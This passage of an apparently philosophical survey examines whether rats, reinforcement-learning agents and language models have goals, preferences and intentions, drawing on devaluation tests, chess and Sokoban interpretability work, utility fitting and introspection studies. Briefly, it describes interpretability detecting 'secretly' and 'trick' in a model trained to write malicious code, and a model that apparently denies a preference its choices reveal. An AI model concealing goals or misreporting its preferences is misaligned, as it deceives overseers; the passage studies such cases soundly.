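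| Computed values, after the illness | 0 | 0.6 | Chain |

The lever's stored value summarises past results without recording that they were sugar, so the illness can't affect it. The computed value changes before the rat presses again, but the stored value falls only when the rat presses and is disappointed. If each press corrects a fifth of the error, the stored value goes from 1 to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51, and the rat switches to the chain after three presses.

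Real rats faced much the same choice in *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000). They pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another, then filled up on one of the foods. Rats with damage to a brain region involved in taste learned both actions normally, but the food's loss of value affected their choices less than it should have when the test was run without food, and only then. It looks as if they could act on the food's lower value when they tasted it, but had trouble recalling that value when they didn't.

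DQN, the Atari player, is a model-free learner. In the earlier example of the door and the vault, suppose we put DQN straight into the vault, where it finds that the treasure is now worthless. Its estimate of the value of taking the treasure falls, but its estimate for opening the door stays high until it has opened the door again. By this test, DQN opens the door out of habit, even though it learned to open it because of the treasure behind it.

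An intermediate kind of learner stores a prediction of which situations each action will eventually lead to, called a successor representation, and multiplies it by the current value of those situations. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that such a learner would also stop pressing the lever when the sugar went bad, so the classic experiments can't distinguish it from a model-based one. The two differ when the route to the outcome changes. Suppose the lever opens a room with sugar in it, and the rat enters the room another way and finds the sugar gone. A model-based learner combines the two facts and stops pressing. The successor learner still predicts sugar until it has pressed the lever and gone into the room again. This matters for the question of intention because it suggests that an action can depend on a represented outcome without step-by-step planning.

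Failing the test is also ambiguous. Garrett (2023) uses simulations to show that a model-based learner can keep working for a devalued food if it has to infer what situation it is in. After long training, a rat may treat the lever box and the place where it fell ill as different situations, and so expect the food in the box to be as good as ever. It would then be pressing the lever to get the food, in the false belief that the food is still good.

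### Choosing again after a lucky accident

Spoiling food is slow, so researchers often use a task that Nathaniel Daw and colleagues devised in 2011 and that *CogBench* (2024) describes. A player goes left, which usually leads to a forest, or right, which usually leads to a harbour. Each action leads to the other place 30% of the time. In either place, the player makes a second choice, which may yield treasure. For example, a player might go left, end up at the harbour by chance, and find treasure there.

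A model-free learner repeats "left" because it was just rewarded for doing so, while a model-based learner switches to "right" because that is the better way to reach the harbour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) treats this switch as the characteristic sign of model-based learning and notes that people rely on it less when the experimenter overloads their working memory.

People mix both strategies. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the usual way to describe the mixture:

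value of an action = w × computed value + (1 − w) × stored value.

Suppose that after the accident the stored values are 1 for "left" and 0 for "right", and that the player now values the harbour at 1 and the forest at 0. The computed values are then 0.3 for "left" and 0.7 for "right". With w at 0.5, the combined values are 0.65 and 0.35, so the player repeats "left". "Right" has the higher combined value once w is above about 0.71.

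The evidence is mixed on whether model-free learning corresponds to habit and model-based learning to action aimed at an outcome. In some experiments, people who relied more on model-based learning were more sensitive when a reward later lost its value. But the phone study found no such link, and in an exploratory analysis, goal-directed behaviour was associated with model-free learning instead. Some theories also hold that habits involve no stored values, because repetition alone strengthens an action. The two algorithms are useful as clear examples of how habits and goal-directed actions could work, but it isn't settled that either describes a rat or a person.

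### Future moves in a chess network

Researchers can look inside a trained network for a representation of an outcome. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this with Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela normally combines a network with a search program that tries out sequences of moves. The researchers studied the network alone, which plays very strong chess even though it processes each position only once to give a probability for each legal move.

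Jenner and colleagues took 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not, and followed the best line of play: the network's move, the opponent's reply, and the network's next move. The network keeps separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares. Using a method called activation patching, they replaced the activity on one square with activity from a slightly altered position. Doing this on the square where the piece would land two moves later would typically reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Most other squares mattered much less. They also found a single connection, one of about 1.5 million, that often carried information from the later move's square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero would reduce a 50% probability of the correct first move to 18% or less. A simple classifier could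 identify the later move from the network's activity 92% of the time.

This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it in choosing the present one. The evidence covers only hard puzzles with one clear solution that the network solved, and it doesn't show that the network searches through alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work to positions up to seven moves ahead and found signs that the network considers several lines of play, though how it does this varies greatly between positions.

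Looking ahead doesn't guarantee that a system will act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated these analyses on puzzles where the network seems to find the right move partway through its computation and then loses it. It concludes that learned preconceptions about good moves can override the look-ahead. A player who works out that a sacrifice wins, but can't bring herself to give up her queen, makes a similar mistake. In such cases the network represents an outcome but acts on something like a habit instead.

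### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

The clearest case so far comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from reward alone. Its designers gave it three rounds of internal computation before each step, but no model of how boxes move.

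Bush and colleagues say that a system plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. To look for sequences, they trained simple classifiers on the network's activity at each square of the board to predict the direction from which the player will next step onto that square and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. These classifiers did far better than ones that saw only the board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

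The evidence for evaluation is weaker, consisting mostly of examples in which the network drops a blocked route or sends a box to a different target. But evaluation is consistent with the finding that the routes predicted the player's later moves more accurately after the researchers made it stand still for five steps. During training, the network began to solve more puzzles when given such a pause at about the same time as the routes appeared.

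To test whether the routes affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short way and a long way to the solution. They then altered the network's activity to mark the short way as "never" and to point towards the long way. The player took the long way in 90% to 99% of cases when the puzzle tested its own path, depending on which layer they altered, and in 56% to 81% when the puzzle tested the route of a box. Random changes of a similar size worked in at most about a third of cases. This comes close to meeting List's condition of causal control, because changing the state that represents the route changes the action to match.

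The network has something like the belief Heyes and Dickinson require, because its routes depend on where the walls and boxes are, and it revises them when walls appear or disappear. The desire is harder to test. The network has no input for the value of a box on a target, and its weights are fixed, so nobody can lower the value of solving puzzles for it as experimenters can lower the value of sugar for a rat. I don't think this rules out a purpose, because an animal whose appetite for sugar could never fade might still press a lever in order to get it. But we can't show that the network values the outcome separately from its tendency to bring it about.

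"Planning" here also means less than it does for Bratman. A 2026 conference abstract, *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, uses this narrower sense to criticize him. It defines planning as using a model to simulate the outcomes of future decisions, and argues that an agent chooses its ends and means together in the simulation, rather than forming intentions first and using them to guide the planning. Bratman could answer that comparing routes is still deliberation, and that the agent has a plan in his sense only once it stops comparing. Nobody has tested whether the Sokoban player sticks to a route when a slightly better one appears.

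### A language model looks for the exit

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods to GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model. The model received a maze as text and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. It chose an optimal step 97% of the time on the smallest mazes and 79% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on a revealed preference for moving, say, up and right.

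In some mazes, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it always did. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken steps were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. If so, these steps were rather like the overtrained rat's presses, though the model left the key alone in most runs.

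The researchers also trained classifiers to reconstruct the maze from the model's activity. The resulting map placed the model and the goal roughly correctly but was poor at showing walls. On average, 58% of the steps that were wrong in the real maze were right on this map, so some errors may come from a false picture of the maze rather than a lack of purpose. But overall, the real maze predicted the model's steps slightly better than the map did. The map fit the steps better when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a step to count as right.

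Another classifier decoded the model's next step correctly 66% of the time after the model had written out its reasoning, compared with 42% before. Before the reasoning, it decoded all of the next five steps correctly in only 7% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So there is some information about later steps, but far less than the full routes in the Sokoban network.

Arghal and colleagues didn't show that the model uses the map. Activation patching changed the model's steps only when they replaced activity in all layers at once. Changing a single layer at the places where they had read the map had no effect. The study therefore gives decent evidence that the behaviour is aimed at a goal, but weaker evidence about the states that produce it. It covers one model and one kind of maze.

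### Why the training method does not settle it

The Sokoban player learned to plan even though it was trained by a model-free method, because reward can strengthen any computation that earns it. Sokoban has far too many positions to store a response to each, and a single bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable, so a network that works out routes will earn more reward than one that doesn't. In a box with one lever, a fixed response earns just as much as representing the outcome would, so training doesn't favor representing it. The variety of the task may therefore matter at least as much as the training method. The Sokoban player also illustrates what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which is to deny that a system has a capacity just because its workings can be described in simpler terms. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a second game and in a different type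 of network, but they leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic task.

Even a system with a good model of its surroundings may act from habit, as the chess network apparently does when it abandons a winning move. To tell whether a trained system is acting from habit or aiming at an outcome, we have to change the outcome or the route to it and see what the system does.

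### Spoiling something for a language model

No study seems to have put a language model through the devaluation test, though several come close. *CogBench* gave language models Daw's task. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) gave Llama a version of the task, with a written record of earlier rounds and their points, and found internal signals similar to the errors DQN learns from. Llama's weights didn't change during the game, so any learning took place in its response to the text. Neither study made a reward worthless and then tested the model before it could learn from the result.

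*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) comes closer to testing for a desire. Seven models wrote essays, translations and other texts, each under two prompts that differed only in what would happen if the text succeeded, such as how many lives it would save in a certain country. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome compared the texts. The outcomes that a model ranked higher didn't work as incentives. This counts against the idea that those rankings direct the models' work. But a model that always does its best, or doesn't believe the promise, would give the same result.

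*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes but does not run an experiment in which a model moves through a maze. The experimenter would add a positive signal to the model's internal activity whenever it reached gold and a negative one whenever it reached mould. The model would then play without the signals, to test whether it had learned, and the experimenter would later reverse them. If the model then went for the mould, it would show that it can relearn, but a creature of habit can do that too. A devaluation test would require changing the signal for gold outside the maze. To pass, the model would have to avoid gold the first time it went back.

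Language models can be tested more simply, by telling them that the reward is now worthless, as psychologists already do with people. One could train a model with reward to pick the lever over the chain, for a short or a long time, then mention in a new conversation that sugar is now worthless. If the model picked the chain at once, its choice would depend on what it represented as the outcome. If it correctly answered that sugar was worthless but kept picking the lever, and did so more often after longer training, it would have a habit in the same sense as the rat.

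## Preferences, plans and self-reports found in language models

Unlike a rat, a language model can answer questions about what it wants and why. Researchers can collect thousands of these answers, but a model trained on human writing might give sensible answers about its preferences whether or not it has any. Researchers can learn more by checking whether the answers are consistent with each other.

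### Fitting utilities to forced choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models on short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The researchers showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

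To get from these answers to numbers, they assumed that the value a model puts on an outcome varies a little from one occasion to the next. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A program then looks for the averages and spreads that best match the answers.

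Suppose a free holiday has an average of 1 and a spread of 0.3, a parrot has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.4, and a parking fine has an average of 0 and a spread of 0.3. The averages for the holiday and the parrot differ by 0.5, and the square root of 0.3² + 0.4² is also 0.5. Their ratio is 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose the holiday over the parrot 84% of the time. It should also choose the parrot over the fine 84% of the time, and the holiday over the fine 99% of the time. If it preferred the fine to the holiday instead, its preferences would form a cycle, and no averages and spreads could fit all three preferences. The quality of the fit therefore measures how coherent the preferences are.

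The larger models had mostly consistent preferences. In the largest, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes, whereas random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of them. The larger models also tended to value a gamble at roughly the average value of its prizes. Simple classifiers could estimate an outcome's utility from the models' internal activity, which suggests that the models represent something like how good an outcome is.

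Some utilities seemed to reflect what an outcome leads to. Mazeika and colleagues invented 20 situations in which an initial state made a good or bad ending more or less likely. The larger models' utilities for the initial states roughly matched the values and probabilities of the endings. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work reduce the chance of a promotion. The models may therefore have relied on what they had already learned about hard work rather than calculating its value from the probabilities they were given.

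The researchers also estimated how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another, by fitting a curve to the utilities of different numbers of lives. By this measure, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States, although it may deny this preference when asked directly. In a person, we might call this an unconscious preference, but a forced choice gives the model no way to answer that all lives are worth the same.

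### Whose ranking is it?

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense. Their results clearly show revealed preferences, but it is less clear that these preferences are the model's own. People rank many outcomes fairly consistently in their writing, so a model that had only learned what people tend to prefer would also produce few cycles, in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The utilities of different models become more alike as the models become more capable, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because the models learned from overlapping text.

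The same study found that a model can produce other rankings on request. When told to answer as Bernie Sanders, a model gave utilities that had a correlation of 0.98 with those it gave as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those it gave as Donald Trump. People can impersonate politicians too, but we can tell an actor's own preferences from his character's because his own continue to affect what he does after the performance. Before treating a model's default ranking as its own, we would want evidence that the ranking affects more than the model's answers to questions about rankings.

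There is a little evidence that language models act on their preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. But the models were only answering questions. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, models didn't write better texts when success would bring about an outcome they ranked higher.

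Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that to have beliefs, desires and intentions, a system needs both internal states that represent the world and robust dispositions to act. They think there is strong evidence that language models have such internal states. For example, Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Classifiers could then predict from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

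To meet the second requirement, a model's outputs must be stable enough that we can best explain them as promoting goals. Goldstein and Levinstein find some signs of this in how models behave in games, but consider the evidence inconclusive. The fitted utilities don't settle the question either, because a ranking could be perfectly stable and still only be a disposition to give certain answers.

### When the order changes the answer

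The outcome a model chooses sometimes depends on the order of the options. When GPT-4o had no firm preference between two outcomes, it often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, since someone who has to choose and doesn't care might as well always say "A". They point out that the fitted utilities predict new answers much better if one first averages the answers over both orders, which counts "always A" as an even split between the outcomes.

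This is weaker evidence than it seems, because averaging would also help if the model had a slight preference that a bias towards "A" was hiding. One could distinguish indifference from a hidden preference by adding a small bonus to one option. If a model is indifferent between a parrot and a book, it should choose the parrot plus a pound, whether that is option A or B. A model might still keep answering "A" if it has a strong bias, or if it can't compare parrots with books, which would violate the completeness axiom.

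Mazeika and colleagues also varied the language, spelling, question wording and option labels, and put the questions after long extracts of code. The utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it stayed much the same. By contrast, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the cultural preferences models express are highly unstable when the question format changes.

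These findings may be compatible. If utilities run from −3 to 3 and a new wording shifts each by about 0.1, the old and new utilities will still have a correlation close to 1, but two outcomes that were only 0.1 apart can easily swap ranks. A model may reliably prefer saving a child's life to receiving a parrot, while its answers to closer choices depend on the wording. We could then ascribe a few broad preferences to it, but a ranking of all 500 outcomes would be falsely precise.

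### A task in a single vector

Even a stable preference doesn't settle what to do. Researchers studying the internals of language models have found two kinds of state that seem closer to intentions. The philosopher Iwan Williams discusses both on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast.

In a 2024 study, Eric Todd and colleagues examined how a language model works out a task from a few examples. If the input is "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model will usually continue with "down". For each task of this kind, they found a compact pattern of internal activity, which they called a function vector. The tasks included giving opposites, translating English into Spanish and naming a country's capital. When they added the vector for opposites to a model's internal activity as it processed the word "common", without any examples, the model produced "rare".

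The vector causes the behaviour it seems to represent, as an intention does. It also leaves the details open, since the same vector produces "down" in one case and "rare" in another.

However, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that the function vectors for one concept depend heavily on the format of the examples. Vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions. Someone who intends to find the opposite of "up" has the same aim whether the question is open-ended or multiple-choice. A function vector may therefore be more like a readiness to complete a certain kind of exercise than an intention. Opiełka and colleagues also found other vectors that represent the concept more consistently across formats, so the model may have a state for opposites in general, but Todd's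 method doesn't pick it out.

### Writing towards a rhyme

The second candidate comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it might have planned an ending from the start.

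The researchers broke the network's activity down into features, each of which corresponds to something recognisable. Many features respond to the input, for instance to a positive tone. Others, which they called output features, make the model more likely to produce a particular word. An output feature for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model had begun the second. It affected both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, and suppressing it made the model much less likely to end the line with "rabbit".

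Maar et al. (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reported a similar effect in a range of models. They added a vector to a model's activity at the end of the first line, which changed both the rhyme and the words before it. The method also worked on answers to questions, where the target might be a word such as "whale". They found this kind of planning even in models with about a billion weights. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, were more cautious. They could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in three families of models, and more easily in the larger ones. But when they replaced that activity with activity from another text, they found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, depended on it.

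The two groups may have measured different things, which would explain why their results seem to conflict. Adding a vector shows that a model *can* use information about the rhyme at the line break, while replacing the activity shows whether the model normally relies on it there. A model might respond to a strong added vector at the line break even if it usually works out the rhyme later, from the first line. If so, a classifier's ability to read a rhyme early does not by itself show that the model is writing towards it.

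The word "planning" is also easy to overinterpret here. *What's the plan?* notes that rhyming needs only limited planning, and that fairly simple programs had already written passable verse.

### How the candidates score

Williams compares function vectors and output features with the marks of intention he takes from the planning literature, and calls the result a "mixed bag".

| Mark | In favour | Against |
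|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Activating the state makes the model do the task or write the word | The state may only describe the text while the model is reading |
| Time scale | "Rabbit" is active several words ahead | A line of verse is short compared with a career |
| Abstraction | "Give the opposite" leaves the word open | It is unclear how abstract these states can be |
| Planning | The need for a rhyme activates suitable words, which then shape the line | The work on function vectors didn't look for such links |
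| Commitment | One ending may be much more likely than the others | Several endings stay active together, and a random draw decides |

The doubt about directive function arises because a model processes all of the user's text before it writes anything. If the text contains a list of opposites, the function vector may become active while the model is still processing the text. The vector isn't making the model do anything at that stage, so it may represent only that the words are opposites. Later, the same vector helps to produce an answer. One pattern of activity could therefore work first like a belief and then like an intention.

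If a state's function depends on why training preserved it, the "rabbit" feature might not have a directive function in a model trained only on prediction. Training might have preserved the feature because it helped to predict how poets end their lines, not because of what it makes the model write. Williams therefore thinks that some language models might have states with a directive function in this stronger sense while others don't.

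Friedman and Duede describe a strict version of this kind of test, in which a state counts as an intention only if it has the standard features of an intention and doesn't also have all the standard features of a belief or of a desire. Neither of Williams's candidates would pass. Williams prefers to describe how they resemble intentions. In a paper listed on PhilPeople, he and several colleagues go a little further and argue that all three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought an artist needs may arise in at least some generative models.

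The case for calling this an intention is weakest on commitment. At the end of the first line, the features for "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" are all active, and all of them influence what follows. Williams says that in ten runs the model might end on "rabbit" seven times and on something else the other three. An intention should have ruled out the other endings. Williams suspects that the problem is fundamental, because these networks always have many features active at once, and making one outcome more likely is usually good enough for the task.

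But the model might have settled on ending the line with a rhyme without settling on which one, since all the active endings rhyme with "grab it". Bratman's video-game player, similarly, perhaps intended to hit one of his two targets but neither in particular. One could test this by looking for the feature that represents the need for a rhyme, then checking whether it stays active throughout the line and whether it stops the model from choosing a better word that doesn't rhyme.

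The model narrows its options as it writes. Once it has printed "His hunger was like a starving", very little except an animal will fit. But this narrowing comes mostly from the printed words, which would exclude "habit" just as firmly if somebody else had written them, so it is not evidence that the model has made a decision.

### Does a written plan add commitment?

A model can also write down its plan before acting on it. If it writes "I'll end on 'rabbit'" and then starts the poem, that sentence becomes part of its input for every later word. A longer-running program can save its plan in a file and reread it at each step. In both cases, a written plan outside the network's momentary activity could keep the choice fixed.

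In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) measured how far written reasoning narrows a model's options. A small model, Mistral-7B, attempted 200 school maths problems, either answering directly or reasoning in writing first. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 5.5% to 53% and reduced the entropy, or uncertainty, of its next word just before the answer from 1.42 bits to 0.37. An entropy of 1.42 bits is like an even choice between two or three words, while 0.37 bits is like a choice where one word has a 93% probability and another has 7%.

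But a person can become certain of an answer without deciding on a course of action. Someone who adds 17 and 25 gets one answer without committing to do anything. In Vera's experiment, the entropy on a particular problem also predicted the result poorly. Arghal and colleagues come closer to studying action, since their classifier decoded a model's next step in a maze more accurately after written reasoning. Neither result shows that the model would have kept to its choice if a slightly better option had appeared.

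In 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* argued that language models probably lack the sustained intentions that people have when they communicate. A professor giving a lecture may intend to finish a certain sentence as part of explaining an objection to utilitarianism, which is itself part of teaching her students something. A model might coordinate what it says for a while within a single session, but not over the long term. A plan saved to a file could have the same layers as the professor's intentions, and it lasts as long as the file does.

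Whether the file amounts to a commitment depends on how the model uses it, just as a plan in a diary is a commitment only if the diary's owner treats it as one. One could test this by replacing a model's saved plan, halfway through a task, with an equally good plan for the same goal. If the model followed the new plan without any sign of conflict, the file would be working like an instruction from someone else. If the model detected that the new plan wasn't the one it had set out to follow, some of the commitment would lie in the model. Detecting the change would require some information about its earlier states.

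### Preferences that models can describe

Some models can describe preferences they acquired in training, even when no one has described those preferences to them. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples in which it chose the riskier of two options. The examples never mentioned a liking for risk. When the researchers asked the model to describe its attitude to risk, it chose words such as "bold".

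This could be self-knowledge, but a simpler explanation is that training might have made the model act more like a bold character in general, and bold characters both take risks and call themselves bold. The model's description would then be correct without depending on the preference it describes. Similarly, a man who joins a motorcycle gang might start to drive faster and boast about his driving, without basing the boasts on how fast he actually drives.

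*Self-Interpretability* (2025), by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, makes this explanation less likely. They trained models to choose between things such as flats, loans and holidays using randomly generated weights. For example, a model might learn to give natural light twice as much weight as quiet surroundings. No familiar type of character has such a set of weights, yet the models could report them fairly accurately. Further training improved their reports, including reports about decisions they hadn't been trained to make with random weights.

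Because the researchers had set the weights, they could check the reports against the models' choices, much as Harries and colleagues did with the doctors and their bar charts. The models seem to have some access to what drives their choices. But both studies only compare a model's reports with its choices, so they can't show how the preference inside the network leads to the report.

### Putting a thought into a model

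Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tests self-reports by changing a model's internal state directly. The researchers recorded the model's activity while it read text in capital letters, and subtracted its activity on a comparison text. They then added the difference, which roughly represents "all caps", to the model's activity in another conversation. In that conversation, they had told the model that they might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. The model replied that it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting.

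The two most capable models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did this about 20% of the time when the injection had the right strength and location. When the researchers injected nothing, none of Anthropic's standard models claimed to notice a thought in 100 trials. The model reported the injection before it had written anything about shouting, so it couldn't have worked out the answer from its own words.

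The study requires a report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes through a route inside the network. The model must also recognise the state before putting it into words. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it is likely to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It might write "I am thinking about" and then "love" because of the stimulation. The answer would be true and caused by the state, but the model would not have noticed the state before naming it. It is harder for a model to answer correctly this way when asked whether it notices an unusual thought. The study still offers only indirect evidence of such recognition, and it acknowledges that models may invent details, such as saying that the thought felt "overly intense".

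### Disowning a word

Another experiment in the study concerns intention more directly. The researchers put a word that didn't fit, such as "bread", into the model's answer, as though the model had written it. When they asked about the word in the next turn, the model said it was an accident. They then repeated the conversation but added a representation of bread to the model's activity before the word appeared. This time the model accepted the word as intentional.

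The text was the same in both conversations, so the model must have been relying on something else. One explanation is that its activity while preparing to answer contained information about what it was going to say, and that it later checked whether this information included "bread" and answered accordingly. This would resemble Anscombe's knowledge without observation, because the later answer would depend on the state that normally directs the writing.

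Alternatively, the model may have no record of which word it intended and may have judged only whether the word fit the conversation. Because its earlier activity already represented bread, "bread" would seem to fit. The model could then claim the word as its own and make up a reason, as people in choice-blindness experiments did for choices they hadn't made.

One could decide between the two by bringing bread into the model's earlier activity without making the model about to say it, for example by having the user mention a bakery just before asking an unrelated question. If the model then accepted "bread" just as readily, it would probably be judging whether the word fitted. If it accepted the word only when its earlier state had been pushing it towards saying "bread", it would have to be tracking something closer to an intention.

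In the second conversation, the model was wrong either way, because the researchers had chosen the word "bread" and also added the thought of bread. The word didn't come from anything the model did for its own reasons. We may still learn from its mistake how it normally distinguishes its own words from other people's, just as we can learn from visual illusions how people normally see. But thinking about bread isn't the same as intending to say "bread", so even a reliable check of this kind might track what the model was thinking about rather than what it intended to say.

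The study also asked models to write a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The models represented aquariums more strongly when told to think about them than when told not to, though they still represented them somewhat in the second case. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had a similar effect. All the models could adjust these representations to some extent, so they seem to have some control over their internal states as well as their words.

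### What a model is ready to say

Most of what goes on in a person's brain never becomes available for them to talk about. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have a similar division. They started from a theory in neuroscience that specialised processes in the brain work separately and unconsciously, and that a piece of information becomes conscious when a "global workspace" makes it available to many of them at once.

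To look for such a workspace, they needed to identify what a model is ready to talk about, whether or not it does. They measured how a small change in the network's activity at one point would affect the words the model might produce then or later, and averaged this effect over a thousand texts. A state might lead to the word "bug" in one text by coincidence, but if it makes "bug" more likely across many texts, the model could probably use that state to talk about bugs. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, the mathematical table of such effects. It produces a short list of words for each point in the network.

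When a model read code containing a bug, the lens could show that the model had detected it. In a model that its developers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". These states also affect what models do. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the state for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while a model read a Spanish text. The model then identified the text as French and named the franc as the currency used before the euro. But when it continued the text, it still wrote in Spanish.

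This resembles the difference between what a person can report and what they do automatically. A model can write correct Spanish while reporting that it is reading French, much as a driver can turn left correctly while thinking about dinner. Removing these states altogether left most of the model's basic abilities intact but damaged its more complex reasoning. Information can also move between the two categories. Models track the number of characters in a line without the count appearing in the lens, but the count does appear when the task requires them to use it.

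The study also links the states a model can report to its conduct. The researchers trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model also behaved better when nobody interrupted it, although they hadn't trained it to, and most of this improvement disappeared when they removed the states that the training had added. What the model was disposed to say about its conduct therefore affected the conduct itself, so the stated principles were more than a plausible story after the fact. This doesn't show that the principles work as the model's reasons every time it cites them.

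Dehaene and Naccache developed the brain theory behind the study, and Anthropic invited them to comment. They call the finding a landmark but list several differences between language models and the brain. In the brain, information normally enters the workspace suddenly and completely, which they call ignition, and recurrent activity then keeps it there. Language models largely lack this activity. The lens also shows about 25 active concepts at a time, while people can usually hold three or four items in mind. Later analyses suggested that the 25 belong to only about six separate ideas. Dehaene and colleagues add that a language model has no body and no lasting memory of its own past. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who was also invited to comment, replicated some of the findings on a different model.

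One of the later analyses is relevant to Williams's worry about commitment. When a model received ambiguous evidence, its early layers represented the ambiguity, but its later layers quickly settled on one interpretation. So these networks can settle a question internally, without a random draw. That experiment concerned what the evidence meant, whereas an intention has to settle what to do. Researchers could look for the same sudden change when a model chooses between two equally good ways of doing a task.

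Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have experiences. On Dehaene and Naccache's theory, being conscious of something means having it in the workspace, so the parallel is relevant to consciousness itself, despite the differences. Searle would not be convinced, because a state could be available for report without being conscious. Someone who cares only about function could use the lens to define an "unconscious preference" in a network as one that affects the model's choices but is not available for report.

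The preference for Japanese over American lives might be an example, if it is a preference. Researchers could give the forced choices to a model that denies having such a preference and check whether nationality appears in the lens. If it did, the model would be representing nationality in a form it could report, and its denial would need an explanation other than lack of access. If nationality affected the choice without appearing in the lens, the denial might be sincere in the limited sense that nothing the model could report contradicted it. But the lens is imperfect and finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so the absence of a preference from the lens would not prove that the model had no access to it.

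## How deliberate choice differs

A person can have a preference, describe it accurately and act on it without ever asking whether she should. To choose deliberately, she also has to consider what else she could do and weigh the reasons for and against each option.

### What deliberation adds

Suppose Ruth gets two offers for her house. A developer will pay more but plans to knock it down, while a young family will pay less and live in it. She thinks of each sale as something she could do. She treats the higher price as a reason to accept the developer's offer, and her fondness for the house as a reason not to. She can tell both buyers to wait until Friday, and reconsider if a neighbour warns her that the developer pays late. Once she decides on the family, her decision guides her to call her solicitor and turn the developer away, as Bratman says an intention should.

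A system can have some of these features without the rest. The Sokoban network did better after a pause, but the researchers decided when it would pause. A person who concludes that she should sell to the family, then signs the developer's contract in a panic, has deliberated but has not chosen deliberately.

Treating something as a reason to act is different from treating it as evidence of what will happen. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) compares predicting that you will lose a contest with deciding to lose it. You predict a loss by considering evidence, such as your opponent's greater skill, but you decide to lose by considering what would be good about losing, for instance that your niece has never won before.

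This matters for language models because training on text improves only their predictions. If such a model continues a story with "Ruth sold to the family", it may have relied on evidence about how similar stories usually go rather than on reasons for the sale. A model trained further by reward might also consider such reasons, but it could write the same sentence.

### Taking one thing to support another

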